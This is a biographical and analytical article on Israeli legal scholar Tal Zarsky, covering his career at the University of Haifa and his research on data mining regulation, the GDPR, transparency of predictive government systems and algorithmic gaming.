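# Tal Zarsky: career and research on privacy, data mining and algorithmic decisions

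## Education, fellowships and posts at the University of Haifa

Tal Z. Zarsky is an Israeli legal scholar who works on privacy, data mining and automated decisions about people. He is a professor of law at the University of Haifa and dean of its Faculty of Law. Since 2002 he has published nearly fifty journal articles, many of them about what companies and governments may do with large amounts of personal data. He often asks how the law should regulate data mining, how much the operators of predictive systems should disclose, and when an automated decision is unfair to the person it concerns.

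Zarsky was elected dean in 2022 and still held the post on 8 October 2026, when the University of Haifa's *Full-Time Faculty* list included him as dean.

### Degrees and the Yale fellowship

Zarsky earned his first degree, in law and psychology, summa cum laude from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2000. He then earned an LL.M. (a master's degree in law) in 2001 and a J.S.D. in 2004 from Columbia Law School in New York. These dates are in his English biography on the University of Haifa's website and in *Tal Zarsky*, a profile by the Israel Institute, which supports the study of modern Israel.

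The J.S.D., or Doctor of the Science of Law, is a research doctorate that some US law schools award. It differs from the J.D., the three-year degree with which most American lawyers qualify. Candidates normally have a law degree already and earn the doctorate by writing a dissertation, as PhD students do. Zarsky's dissertation was about data mining in the internet society. He began publishing before he received the degree. The first article on the university's list, about the settlement of a privacy dispute with the online advertising company DoubleClick, came out in 2002, and four more on information privacy followed by 2005.

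He also held a fellowship at the Information Society Project, a centre at Yale Law School that studies how the internet and other information technologies affect law and society. None of his biographies gives its dates. His entry among the past fellows of NYU School of Law, from the academic year 2010–2011, describes the Yale fellowship in the present tense, while the University of Alberta's *Zarsky*, a speaker's biography for an online conference in 2014, describes it in the past tense. If both were up to date, Zarsky was a Yale fellow in about 2010 and the fellowship had ended by 2014.

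The start of the fellowship is harder to date. Jack Balkin, the constitutional scholar who founded the Yale centre, co-edited a 2005 book on virtual worlds to which Zarsky contributed a chapter. The two were also among the six editors of *Cybercrime* (2007). The connection therefore probably goes back to the years just after Zarsky's doctorate, whatever the formal dates of the fellowship.

### From lecturer to dean

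Zarsky joined the Haifa faculty in 2004, the same year Zarsky earned the doctorate, and has stayed there. Zarsky gives this starting date in a short Hebrew statement written as a candidate for the university's Senate.

Zarsky was a senior lecturer, the Israeli rank below associate professor, during his year at NYU in 2010–2011, and he still held that rank in the Alberta biography of 2014. By January 2018 he was a professor and vice dean, according to a faculty biography that Mozes (מוזס) posted in 2018 as *Tal Zarsky*, so he was promoted to professor in the three or four years between those two biographies. The Senate statement is undated, but Zarsky signed it as a full professor and vice dean, so he had reached the top rank before the election of 2022.

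In the same statement, Zarsky mentioned a recent sabbatical in the United States, management posts in research centres and the law faculty, and service on Senate committees, mostly ones dealing with computing. He wrote that he wanted to raise the university's standing and let its best staff fulfil their potential. He did not name the research centres. The Haifa Center for Law and Technology is an obvious candidate, given the subject, but the University of Haifa's page about him, *Prof. Tal Zarsky*, lists only the deanship.

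Zarsky wrote an editors' note for the *Haifa Law Review* in 2015 and another with his Haifa colleague Ronen Perry in 2019. He must have been one of the journal's editors in both years, although the position isn't listed in his biographies.

The faculty announced his election as dean on 24 April 2022. The University of Haifa's *NEW DEAN TO OUR FACULTY* reports that the vote was unanimous but does not mention rival candidates, plans or the length of the term. The public record of Zarsky's work as dean is mostly ceremonial and too thin to judge his deanship. In June 2026, for instance, the faculty held its sixteenth Haifa law conference, on law, government and responsibility in a time of crisis. The programme, the University of Haifa's *כנס חיפה למשפט ה–16* (2026), lists the dean among those giving opening greetings, together with the university's rector, the president of the Haifa District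 Court and the head of the Israel Bar Association. Zarsky has continued to publish research while dean, with an article on defective smart cars, written with Sharon Cop, in 2023 and two long co-written articles in the spring of 2025.

Zarsky has taught subjects outside technology law throughout his career. He was already teaching contract and property law by the time of his NYU fellowship, and both are still among his research areas.

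### Visiting posts

Only Zarsky's visit to NYU, in 2010–2011, has a firm date. NYU lists him as a "Global Research Fellow". Haifa calls the post a Global Hauser Fellowship in its biographies, after the Hauser Global Law School Program, through which NYU brings in scholars from abroad. Perry had held an NYU fellowship with the same title a few years earlier.

The English and Hebrew versions of the university's biography differ on his other visits. The English one lists academic visits and teaching appointments at the law schools of the universities of Pennsylvania, Amsterdam and Ottawa, in addition to the fellowships at Yale and NYU. The Hebrew one, the University of Haifa's *פרופ’ טל ז’רסקי* ("Prof. Tal Zarsky"), lists NYU, Yale, Amsterdam, Leiden and Ottawa as places where he did research and lectured, so it includes Leiden but not Pennsylvania. Neither version is necessarily wrong, since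 both lists are introduced as partial and a guest lecture may count in one and not in the other. Neither list has dates.

In an author's note in the journal *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*, Zarsky thanked the participants in a lecture at the University of Amsterdam about the article. The University of Haifa's list has only one article by him in that journal, "Privacy and Manipulation in the Digital Age", from 2019, so the lecture took place that year or shortly before. It is unclear whether this was the Amsterdam visit mentioned in the biographies.

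In his Senate statement, Zarsky wrote that he had just returned from a sabbatical in the United States. This trip came after his year at NYU, because he was a senior lecturer in 2010–2011 and a full professor when he wrote the statement. The destination may have been Pennsylvania, but that is a guess.

### Advisory work and public comment

According to biographies from the time of his NYU fellowship, Zarsky advised Israeli regulators and legislators. By 2014 his biographies also listed commercial entities among those he advised, and the current Hebrew biography includes advice to government and private bodies abroad on privacy and technology. He has also sat on advisory boards and regularly assesses articles and grant applications for international foundations.

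The sources name very few of the bodies Zarsky advised. He wrote in the Senate statement that he belonged to public committees for the advancement of privacy but did not say which, and the biographies are equally general about the regulators and companies. This matters somewhat for a scholar of regulation, because readers of his articles might want to know which firms or agencies with a stake in the rules he had advised.

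The exception is a project at Johns Hopkins University in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments were then considering digital contact tracing, which uses phones and other devices to work out who has recently been near an infected person. It could warn people faster than health workers could by interview and telephone, but it could also require data about where people go and whom they meet. Zarsky was a member of a group on the ethics and governance of these tools, led by the bioethicist Jeffrey Kahn. Johns Hopkins University Press published the group's guidance as *Digital Contact Tracing for Pandemic Response* in 2020.

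Zarsky has also commented on telecommunications policy in the Israeli press, chiefly in the business daily *Globes*. The Hebrew biography lists these items by headline. In 2012 he was sceptical of a government committee's recommendations for the telecommunications market and wanted Israel to look at precedents abroad. In 2013 he predicted that Israel would end up with no more than three mobile operators. Early in 2018, soon after US regulators had voted to repeal net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike), he wrote an opinion piece with a headline to the effect that this might not be so bad. In another item that year he said the change could lead to innovation. Headlines simplify, and editors usually write them, but these suggest that he wants to see what a market will do before regulating it, at least in telecommunications.

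### Contracts, queues and cybersecurity

A good part of Zarsky's published work falls outside the three questions about data and automated decisions. The longest-running topic in this other work is consumer contracts, on which Zarsky wrote eight articles with Shmuel (Samuel) Becher between 2008 and 2025. They focus on the standard-form contract, which the seller writes and the buyer accepts without negotiating and usually without reading. Becher and Zarsky have asked whether it matters that nobody reads online terms, how far disclosure helps, when buyers should have the right to cancel, and what changes once customers can compare experiences on the internet. The latest article, the 65-page "Big Mistake(s)", appeared in the *Florida Law Review* on 2 May 2025, according to the University of Haifa's research portal.

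With Perry, Zarsky wrote articles in 2014 and 2015 on how the law allocates scarce goods. "Queues in Law" covers first come, first served, a second article covers lotteries, and a third covers turn-taking. A queue rewards whoever arrives early, a lottery treats all claimants equally regardless of merit, and turn-taking gives each claimant the good for part of the time. Unlike the predictive systems Zarsky was writing about in the same years, none of these methods requires a forecast of how a claimant will behave. Perry and Zarsky also published two articles on who should pay when an anonymous person defames someone online.

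Zarsky's work on cybersecurity is more recent. In 2017 Zarsky and Eldar Haber, another Haifa colleague, published one article in English and one in Hebrew on protecting critical infrastructure against attack. A 2021 article covers breach notification, the duty to tell people that their data have leaked. "Cybersecurity Spillovers", written with Mark Verstraete, followed in 2022. Zarsky has also written on copyright, virtual worlds and electronic identity, and published an article with Nadav Berman on whether the biblical idea of a covenant can help explain the relationship between online platforms and their users.

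### Four basic terms

The rest of Zarsky's research depends on a few technical ideas, and a bank deciding on loans can serve to introduce them.

*Data mining* is the automated search of large datasets for patterns that nobody specified in advance. Suppose a bank has the records of a million old loans. If an employee suspects that young borrowers default more often and uses a computer to check, that is an ordinary query, because the employee supplied the idea. In data mining, the software compares a very large number of combinations of traits and picks out those that go together with default. Some of these patterns will make sense to the bank's staff. Others, perhaps a link between default and the time of day people apply, may hold up well in the data although no one can explain them.

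The bank can use such patterns to build a *predictive model*, a rule learned from past cases that estimates how a new case will turn out. The bank enters an applicant's details and the model returns, say, a 7 per cent chance of default. This figure is based on how other people behaved. If the model is accurate, about seven in every hundred applicants with that score would fail to repay, but the bank cannot tell from the score which applicants they would be.

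The model's estimate affects the applicant only when the bank acts on it. An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely determines, from data. If the bank's software rejects everyone whose estimated risk exceeds 5 per cent, our applicant gets no loan, and no employee has to look at the file. Having an employee sign the refusal would change little if the employee always follows the software, so the definition includes decisions that the system largely determines.

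*Transparency* means disclosing what data a system uses, how it analyses them or how its operators apply the results. The bank might publish the list of facts it collects about applicants, the workings of the model or the 5 per cent limit, and it could publish any one of these without the others. An applicant may know that the bank looks at unpaid phone bills but not know how heavily they count or how close the application came to succeeding.

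## Regulating data mining: from the doctoral work to the GDPR

Around 2002 many companies had the records for data mining but lacked the means to analyse them. Zarsky starts from this gap in *Mine Your Own Business!*, an article in the 2002–2003 volume of the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*. Memory was cheap, so firms stored even trivial information in the hope of using it one day. By one estimate he cites, they processed only 7 per cent of what they recorded. He argues that surveillance gives little ground for concern until somebody records and analyses the results.

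Most privacy scholars of the time thought surveillance was harmful in itself, because people under constant observation conform and hold back. Zarsky set aside the debate about privacy rights for pragmatic reasons and examined what companies could do to their customers with the data. His article offers little argument against the view that surveillance wrongs people even if nobody looks at the data.

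### How data mining closes the gap

Data mining closes the gap because the software needs no question from an analyst. Zarsky describes two main methods.

The first is clustering. An insurer has files on its policyholders and wants to know what to sell to new customers. Its software groups the policyholders by whatever similarities it finds. The insurer then checks which policy is most common in each group and settles on seven groups. When it knows only a few facts about a prospective customer, it places her in the group she most resembles and offers her that group's most common policy.

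The second method produces association rules, which have the form "if A and B, then C with probability P". Analysts rank these rules by *support* and *confidence*. Suppose a bookshop has 1,000 past orders, 50 of them include a philosophy book, and 40 of those 50 also include a French film. The rule "if a philosophy book, then a French film" has a support of 4 per cent (40 of 1,000 orders) and a confidence of 80 per cent (40 of 50). The analyst sets a minimum for each. If the minimum is too high, the software returns only obvious rules, and if it is too low, it returns many far-fetched ones.

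Both methods affect people outside the database as well as those in it. The prospective customer has told the insurer almost nothing, and most of what the insurer infers about her comes from other people's files. She could guard her own data carefully and still receive an offer or price based on theirs.

### Which harms data mining makes worse

Zarsky uses invented consumers named after colours to examine the usual privacy complaints. He asks whether data mining makes each problem worse, and often thinks it does not.

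Mr. Black loses his job because an employee of his insurer sells the news of his heart attacks to his employer. This is a serious abuse, but it requires only the raw record, not data mining. Mr. Blue pays too much for insurance because his insurer has confused him with a neighbour who takes Prozac. Mining might help catch such errors, since a false entry tends to stand out from the pattern around it. Mining might also reduce junk mail. One company found that it could send half as many advertisements and still reach 90 per cent of its best prospects. Zarsky ranks racial discrimination low too, partly because software that forms its own groups does not start from an analyst's prejudices.

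Zarsky is least convincing on Ms. Gray, whose insurer treats her as a risk-taker because she subscribes to a scuba magazine and travels to the Himalayas every year. In fact, she subscribes because she is writing about the dangers of extreme sports, and she travels to visit her son. Zarsky calls the objection based on her case weak because a human reviewer could have made the same mistake. But a model repeats that mistake for everyone who shares her pattern, not just in one file.

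Zarsky ranks two harms highest. The first is a kind of price discrimination, which he illustrates with Mr. Yellow, a philosophy student from a prominent family who buys all his books online. Mr. Yellow goes straight to the book he wants, never looks for a discount and pays with his parents' credit card. The seller notices this and stops telling him about cheaper shipping. It also adds a little to each price, and adds more near the end of the semester, when he needs books urgently.

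Zarsky does not object in general to charging people different prices, which can correct a single price that is too high for some customers and too low for others. In this case, he objects to the seller exploiting the student's haste and inattention and keeping the proceeds. Mr. Yellow also cannot protect himself by bargaining over his data, because he cannot tell whether a given piece of information is worthless or will place him in a profitable cluster.

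The example shows how such a scheme could work but not how common it was. Zarsky credits it to Eli Noam, a professor at Columbia's business school, who had said such practices were at least possible.

Zarsky calls the other harm the *autonomy trap*, a phrase he borrows from the legal scholar Paul Schwartz. A person reveals some interests, a content provider sends material chosen to fit them, the material shapes what the person looks for next, and the cycle repeats. In Zarsky's fictional case, the meat industry calculates that a man named John has a 67.4 per cent chance of becoming a vegetarian within two years. It sends him steakhouse coupons and makes sure he sees no promotions for tofu. The campaign sways only 50 of every 1,000 people like John, but that covers its costs because it runs automatically. Zarsky worries more about the same technique in news and politics, where it could steer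 opinions. He admits that the argument is abstract and that legislators would probably want to see concrete damage first.

### From a public campaign to regulation

The Yale article ends with a plan for a public campaign. Zarsky thought people worried about the wrong cases. They would be outraged on behalf of Mr. Black, whose story is simple, but would hardly notice Mr. Yellow. Yet public pressure had already made companies drop unpopular plans, including a Lotus product containing personal information for retailers, so a campaign might work if it kept to price discrimination and the autonomy trap. If it added weaker complaints, data miners would refute them and the campaign would lose momentum.

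He hoped that informed consumers would give away less data and demand payment for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with his account of Mr. Yellow, who could know all about data mining and still not know what any single fact about himself was worth. Pressure on companies and legislators seems the more promising part of his plan.

In *Desperately Seeking Solutions* (2004), Zarsky moved further in that direction, arguing that awareness can only be a first step and that consumers also need regulation, because public opinion is easily influenced and shifts to other subjects. Existing proposals ranged from industry self-regulation to strict government control, and changing technology made it harder to choose between them.

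### Rules on collection, analysis and use

To compare such proposals, Zarsky divides the flow of personal data into three stages: a company collects the data, analyses them and uses the results. A law can intervene at any stage, and in principle blocking one is enough to prevent the final harm. Zarsky (2004), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, gives American examples for the first and last stages. The Cable Communications Policy Act bars cable companies from collecting information they do not need to provide the service. The "Do Not Call" list lets telemarketers keep their data but restricts how they use them. For analysis, he points to European law, which limits the processing of sensitive categories such as trade union membership.

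In the example of Mr. Yellow, a collection rule could forbid the bookseller to record whether he looks for discounts. The shop would then find it much harder to identify him as a careless buyer, but it would also lose information that it might use to recommend books or offer him a bargain. The rule would not protect him completely, because the shop could still guess his habits from a few permitted facts and the behaviour of similar customers.

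A rule on analysis could let the shop keep its records but forbid it to search them for the weeks when each customer is most desperate. But nobody knows beforehand what a search will find, so legislators would have to guess which patterns will be harmful. A broad ban would also prohibit useful analysis, such as credit card companies looking for patterns in a customer's purchases over time to spot fraud.

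A rule on use could forbid the shop to raise a price because of a customer's profile. This would address the harm directly without restricting recommendations or fraud detection. But the profile would still exist, and an employee could sell it or a hacker could steal it. The shop could also evade the rule by keeping one list price and quietly giving discounts to everyone except Mr. Yellow. The subtitle of *Desperately Seeking Solutions* refers to "implementation-based solutions", and "implementation" is Zarsky's other word for the use stage. That emphasis makes sense for the harms he ranked highest.

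### The DoubleClick dispute

The dispute over DoubleClick in 2001 and 2002 began with data collection. The company placed advertisements on many websites and used cookies, small files stored on visitors' computers, to recognise the same browser across sites. Internet users sued. By Zarsky's account, they complained that DoubleClick was gathering their search queries, the text they typed into forms and their movements within affiliated sites.

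A federal court in New York rejected their claims under three statutes in 2001. It held that DoubleClick had authorisation under the anti-hacking law, that the plaintiffs had not shown a criminal or otherwise wrongful motive under the wiretap law, and that they had not proved the $5,000 in losses that the computer fraud law required. The loss requirement shows how badly existing law fitted the problem, since a slightly higher price for a book or a slightly narrower choice of news would rarely add up to $5,000 for anyone.

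In a 2002 settlement with a group of state attorneys general, DoubleClick agreed to provide a "cookie viewer", a tool that would let people see the categories the company had assigned to them. Zarsky reviewed the settlement critically in an article that the University of Haifa lists as *Cookie Viewers and the Undermining of Data-Mining*. A viewer shows people one result of the analysis stage. Mr. Yellow might learn that an advertiser had filed him under philosophy, but not that a bookseller charged him more because of it.

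### Transparency, anonymity and pseudonymity

*Thinking Outside the Box*, the final chapter of Zarsky's doctoral thesis, is about three ideas that do not fit into the three stages because they would change the whole environment in which data circulate.

The most radical proposal was to open personal data to everyone instead of restricting their collection, as the science fiction writer David Brin had argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998). In one version, a company could gather data about its customers only if its hundred top officers published the same facts about themselves. Zarsky takes the proposal seriously and works out its limits. Homes, family life, health, the content of conversations, trade secrets and data about children would all remain private. Records of where people go, whom they meet and with whom they do business would still be public.

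He then tests this society against the harms from his earlier article. It does well on errors, provided that people have a right to correct the records they can now see. It also does surprisingly well on overcharging. The bookseller can overcharge Mr. Yellow only if it knows what he is willing to pay, has some market power over him and can prevent others from reselling him the book more cheaply. If rival shops can see what he pays, they can offer him a better deal. This works best if the public record includes the price, but Zarsky thinks it extremely likely that the record would contain only general information about each sale.

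The idea fails when applied to crime. Brin expected people to watch over one another, but Zarsky cites experiments by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, who found that a witness is less likely to help when more witnesses are present. If everyone online were watching, nobody in particular would feel responsible. Criminals could also look up who was alone or easily deceived.

Equal access to data would not give people equal power, because a large firm can mine the data far better than a customer can. Zarsky concludes that transparency has "incurable side effects".

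Zarsky writes that complete anonymity would solve the privacy problems but would also stop the flow of information and create other serious problems. He settles on pseudonymity, in which people use several identities. Mr. Yellow might buy philosophy books under one name and groceries under another. Each shop could still learn something about him, but the shops would have trouble combining what they learned. Pseudonymity can also be traceable, so that authorities can remove some of the protection when they suspect wrongdoing.

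The main weakness is that the identities are hard to keep apart. Zarsky had observed in the Yale article that data mining tools could detect and correct false names and altered identity numbers. As those tools improve, a second name protects its user less, unless the law also forbids companies to link it to the first.

### Four conflicts between the GDPR and big data

By 2017 the European Union had adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which intervened at all three stages and was due to apply from May 2018. Nine months before that date, Zarsky (2017) argued in *Incompatible* that the regulation failed to deal properly with *big data*, the analysis of very large and varied collections of data. He picked out four of the GDPR's central concepts, each of which conflicts with something he had described in 2003 as essential to data mining.

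*Purpose limitation* requires a company to specify why it is collecting data and forbids it to reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. Data mining, however, finds patterns that nobody set out to look for. A bookseller that collects addresses to deliver books cannot tell customers what it will find when it searches the orders five years later. It can either describe the purpose in terms too vague to mean anything or go back to every customer for consent.

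*Data minimisation* limits a company to the data necessary for its purpose, but it may become clear only afterwards which data are necessary. The hour when customers order looks irrelevant to a bookshop until it turns out to predict which orders are fraudulent, and a shop that has deleted those records can't discover the connection.

The third concept is *automated decisions*. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Big data analysis is valuable largely because it runs without people, and having an employee review each result gives up much of the saving. The scope of the rule was also unclear. According to *How big will big data be under the GDPR*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the provision was a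 late compromise that left its effect on big data open to interpretation. For example, it is hard to say whether charging someone two euros more for a book would be a significant effect.

Finally, the regulation gives extra protection to *special categories* of data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. This assumes that sensitive data can be distinguished from ordinary data. In 2003 Zarsky had already described how a company could find patterns typical of a minority and then identify other people who fitted them, including those who had chosen to keep their membership private. If a list of purchases can reveal an illness, almost any large dataset may contain sensitive information, and the special rules would apply either to nearly all data or to an arbitrary part of it.

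Zarsky expected that either many of the provisions would quickly become irrelevant, or companies would obey them and do worse analysis, which would hold back innovation in Europe without necessarily giving Europeans more privacy. This forecast is difficult to disprove, because widespread evasion would confirm the first outcome and widespread compliance could be mistaken for the second. The claim about privacy, however, can be tested. If Europeans gained real protection, that might have justified the lost innovation.

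### The case that the GDPR leaves room

Mayer-Schönberger and Padova had given a more hopeful reading the year before in *Regime Change?* (2016). They agreed that the regulation tightened the rules on collection, but found its effects on purpose limitation and on how long companies may keep data mixed. They also identified an exception that leaves member states some discretion, and described it as a "rather surprising avenue" that could permit big data applications on a much larger scale than before.

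The GDPR contains a limited exception of this kind. It treats reuse for statistical purposes as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards, but according to its preamble nobody should use the results to support decisions about a particular person. Under that reading, our bookseller may search its old orders and discover that students pay more in the last weeks of the semester, but it may not rely on the exception to raise Mr. Yellow's price. The exception therefore gives more freedom to analyse data while still restricting how the results are used, which is close to the approach Zarsky emphasised in 2004. It is much less useful to companies that want to act on individual predictions, as most do.

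The Article 29 Working Party, the body in which the EU's data protection authorities then met, wanted purpose limitation to stay strict. When a draft of the regulation contained a broad exception to the compatibility requirement, it asked legislators to delete the exception and to list factors for judging each new use. The final text has such a list, which requires a company to consider, among other things, how the new purpose relates to the old one and what the consequences for people might be. The conflict Zarsky identifies with purpose limitation is therefore real but not absolute, since a new purpose can be allowed if it is close enough to the first.

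### Court rulings and the 2025 reform proposal

The EU's Court of Justice has given the rules more force than Zarsky's first scenario suggested. In 2023 it held in the *SCHUFA* case that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2024 it told Meta that data minimisation rules out using all of a person's data for targeted advertising without limits on time or type.

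In February 2025, the court ruled in the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a result. In September, however, it limited the GDPR's reach by holding that data under a pseudonym are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. Because the GDPR does not apply to data that are not personal, companies have a reason to pass on data in pseudonymous form. This loosely resembles the pseudonymity Zarsky favoured in 2004, except that the company chooses the pseudonym and keeps the key linking it to a person.

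In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to loosen the regulation itself. Its Digital Omnibus included changes on three of the four points in *Incompatible*. Reuse of data for research or statistics would count as compatible with the original purpose without the usual weighing of factors. A company could automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. AI developers would get a limited exemption for sensitive data that remain in their datasets despite efforts to keep them out.

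## How far predictive systems should be disclosed

Zarsky's early articles were mostly about companies, but from about 2011 he also wrote about governments that use predictive models to choose whom to search, investigate or audit. Unlike a bookseller's customers, taxpayers who distrust the tax authority cannot go elsewhere, and they may have no way of finding out why it picked them for an audit.

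Zarsky's 2011 article in the *Penn State Law Review*, *Governmental Data Mining and its Alternatives*, argues that the debate about government data mining needs a proper comparison with the alternatives and has lacked one. It sets out four ways to pursue security and law enforcement without extensive data mining, and a fifth that uses some of it while trying to limit the harm. The comparison matters because an agency that gives up its predictive model still has to decide whom to investigate. A tax authority, for example, might pick returns at random or rely on an inspector's hunch.

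Zarsky concluded that the public might dislike data mining more than the other options, even though it gives courts the least reason to intervene. He suggested that the majority may dislike it because it does not shift risks and burdens onto weaker groups. A search policy aimed at one minority barely affects everyone else, whereas a model might flag anybody. But if courts mostly stay out, someone else has to check the model and needs to know something about it to do so.

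### What to disclose, to whom and why

Zarsky took up this problem in *Transparent Predictions*, a 2013 article in the *University of Illinois Law Review* about predictive models in federal tax collection and law enforcement. Many people were calling for transparency, but he thought it was unclear what they meant by it. He divided prediction into the collection, analysis and use of data, much as he had in 2004, and asked what an agency could disclose at each stage.

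At the collection stage, the agency could list the datasets it draws on. At the analysis stage, it could publish its source code, though few people could read it. It could also choose a model that ordinary people can interpret, so opacity is partly a policy decision. At the use stage, it could explain what officials do with the predictions and how often those predictions are wrong. It could disclose any of this to the public or only to a smaller group.

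The article is long and, as Danaher (2014) complained in *Big Data, Predictive Algorithms and the Virtues of Transparency (Part One)*, something of a "sprawling mess". It centres on four justifications for disclosure: accountability, accuracy, privacy and autonomy. They do not all support disclosing the same things.

Disclosure can hold officials accountable because those who must reveal what they do may avoid biased choices for fear of embarrassment or losing office. This requires an attentive public. Taxpayers probably want to know which of their records the authority searches, so disclosure at the collection stage has a good chance of working. Far fewer people can follow the analysis, and the programmers who settle many of its details are not elected. The public may care about error rates, but the rules for using predictions can be too technical to cause much outrage. Danaher also warns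 that officials who fear public anger may give in to popular prejudice.

Disclosure meant to improve accuracy must include the analysis itself, because outside experts can improve a model only if they see how it works. The same details would help experts who want to sabotage it, so Zarsky suggests limiting disclosure to a trusted group. In a second post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher found this suggestion banal. He noted that agencies already vet outsiders and that Edward Snowden had been a contractor for the US National Security Agency. He also thought that accountability and accuracy might be one justification, since both aim at better results. It still seems useful to separate them, because accountability depends on a broad public and accuracy on a few specialists.

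Privacy is a weaker ground for disclosure. Telling people that an agency is mining their data does not protect them unless they can stop it, and a tax authority is unlikely to give them that choice. Zarsky also worries that insisting on people's control over their data would be paternalistic when many are willing to give up that control.

Zarsky relies more on autonomy. He argues that a person singled out by the state should be able to learn why, and he connects this principle with due process and the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches. The person needs an account of how the analysis worked and how officials used the result, not just a list of datasets. Giving that account requires a model that people can interpret. Zarsky would also consider giving it to the general public, because information disclosed to one person tends to leak, and a partial leak can mislead.

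Danaher doubts that agencies would accept a simpler model if a more complex one predicted better. Coglianese and Lehr (2018), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, are more optimistic. They expect technical advances to make machine learning easier to explain and argue that governments can meet legal demands for transparency while improving accuracy.

### Evasion, stigma and secrecy

Disclosing how a predictive system works can help people evade it. According to Danaher's third post for the IEET, Zarsky thinks this risk depends on what the agency reveals. A list of datasets is of little use to an evader if the datasets are vast, and source code helps only people with technical skill. Evaders would gain most from learning the *proxies*, the observable facts that a model uses to estimate something unobservable.

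A predictive model might use a minor offence as a sign of a more serious one. Publishing this proxy would discourage the minor offence but also show serious criminals what to avoid. A model might instead use innocent conduct, such as treating large donations to charity as a sign of tax evasion. If this proxy were published, evaders would stop donating, and honest people might give less for fear of an audit. If the proxy is a trait that nobody can change, publishing it gives evaders little help but may stigmatise everyone who has the trait.

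Zarsky illustrates the danger of stigma with his own profession. If a model found that law professors who write about transparency were more likely to evade tax, the public might start to suspect them of unrelated crimes. People might also mistake a statistical tendency among New Yorkers for a character flaw in every New Yorker. A model can create new suspect groups, which may have no organisation to defend them. Better public education about statistics would reduce the problem, but Danaher suspects that many governments would find it easier to say nothing.

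Zarsky also says that disclosure could damage government policy and authority. Disclosure is also often refused because a contractor owns the software. In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman (2018) used public records requests to see whether citizens could learn what policy judgements were built into government algorithms. The requests almost never produced meaningful transparency. Agencies and contractors made overly broad claims of trade secrecy, but Brauneis and Goodman concluded that people usually need governments to write down what an algorithm is supposed to achieve and how officials put it into practice, not to release the secret code.

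*Transparent Predictions* closes by setting out a policy framework for achieving transparency and describing the risks that transparency cannot reduce. Zarsky calls for other kinds of regulation to address those risks.

### An invented tax audit

The effects of disclosing a predictive system depend heavily on the audience. In an invented example, a tax authority's model flags self-employed people who claim charitable donations worth more than 8 per cent of their declared income. It flags 1,000 returns, and auditors find that 300 of them understate income.

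One of the 700 honest taxpayers is a carpenter. She needs to know that her donations led to the audit, what records the authority used, and how to correct them. If a charity reported the same gift twice, she can find and correct the mistake without knowing that the limit is 8 per cent.

An outside expert would need the exact rule and a sample of tax returns with names removed to test whether another rule would catch more evaders with fewer wasted audits. The expert would also need results from some randomly chosen audits, because audits of only flagged returns cannot show how many evaders the rule missed.

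An oversight body would need all of this and a breakdown of the results by group, as a study of US tax audits illustrates. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, Stanford researchers working with US Treasury economists analysed more than 148 million anonymised tax returns and about 780,000 audits for 2014. American tax returns do not record race, so the team estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. Blank and Osofsky (2024), in *Democratic Accountability and Tax Enforcement*, report the team's estimate that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. No individual explanation or list of datasets would have revealed this disparity. The finding also casts doubt on Zarsky's suggestion that data mining avoids shifting burdens onto weaker groups, at least to the extent that software selected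 the returns.

An evader would learn little from the breakdown by group or from the fact that 30 per cent of the audits succeed. The exact limit would be much more useful. If 200 of the 300 evaders reduced their claimed donations to 7.9 per cent of income, the model would flag only 800 returns, and the auditors would catch 100 evaders. The success rate would fall to 12.5 per cent, while all 700 honest donors would still face an audit. The evaders would lose part of their tax deduction, but that loss might be small compared with the tax they avoid by hiding the rest of their income.

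### Gaming and countermoves

Five years later, Zarsky studied this kind of evasion in detail with Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Arizona. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines *gaming* as a deliberate change that alters an algorithm's estimate of a person but not the quality the algorithm is supposed to measure. Strapping a fitness tracker to a dog to improve a health score is gaming, but taking up exercise is not, because the person's health improves too. Bambauer and Zarsky use the word neutrally, so it covers preparation courses for college entrance tests as well as fraud.

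They describe four types of gaming and apply three of them to drug couriers. American police guidelines told officers to look for drivers with a single key on the keyring, fast-food bags in the car and an air freshener. A drug ring could practise *avoidance* by taking roads the police do not watch, or *altered conduct* by keeping its cars clean and adding keys to the keyring. It could also try *obfuscation* by sending out cars that fit the description but carry no drugs, to waste police time. The fourth type, *altered input*, means supplying false information, as when a taxpayer understates income on a return.

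A system's designers can respond by collecting more data, making the model more complex or random, changing it often, relying on facts that people cannot easily change, or disclosing less. Secrecy is not realistic for the police, who have to explain most stops and searches. They can instead watch a bridge that couriers cannot avoid or use dogs to detect the smell of drugs.

But these other defences also do harm, often to the wrong people. Checks at a bridge burden people who live nearby the most. A credit model that gives more weight to postcodes may make more mistakes about people in poor neighbourhoods. Frequent changes reduce gaming overall but give an advantage to anyone with the resources to keep studying the model. A law that forbids secrecy could therefore leave people worse off if it leads designers to use one of these alternatives.

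Gaming has unequal effects too. It takes information, time and sometimes a willingness to lie, so the wealthy and well educated usually have an advantage. A drug ring has much more reason to study police methods than innocent drivers, who risk only a short delay. As the ring learns to avoid searches, innocent drivers and petty criminals make up a larger share of the people police search, just as the honest donors did in the tax example.

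Bambauer and Zarsky judge all this by its effects on autonomy, accuracy, fair distribution and cost. They refuse to rank these values and make only modest recommendations. They argue that gaming can be a legitimate way to resist an unwelcome judgement and, in extreme cases, to escape a state that abuses criminal law to persecute a group. American law sometimes protects gaming. Some states forbid employers to demand applicants' social media passwords, which lets applicants decide what an employer sees. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal convictions, which pushes them towards facts that applicants may be able to influence.

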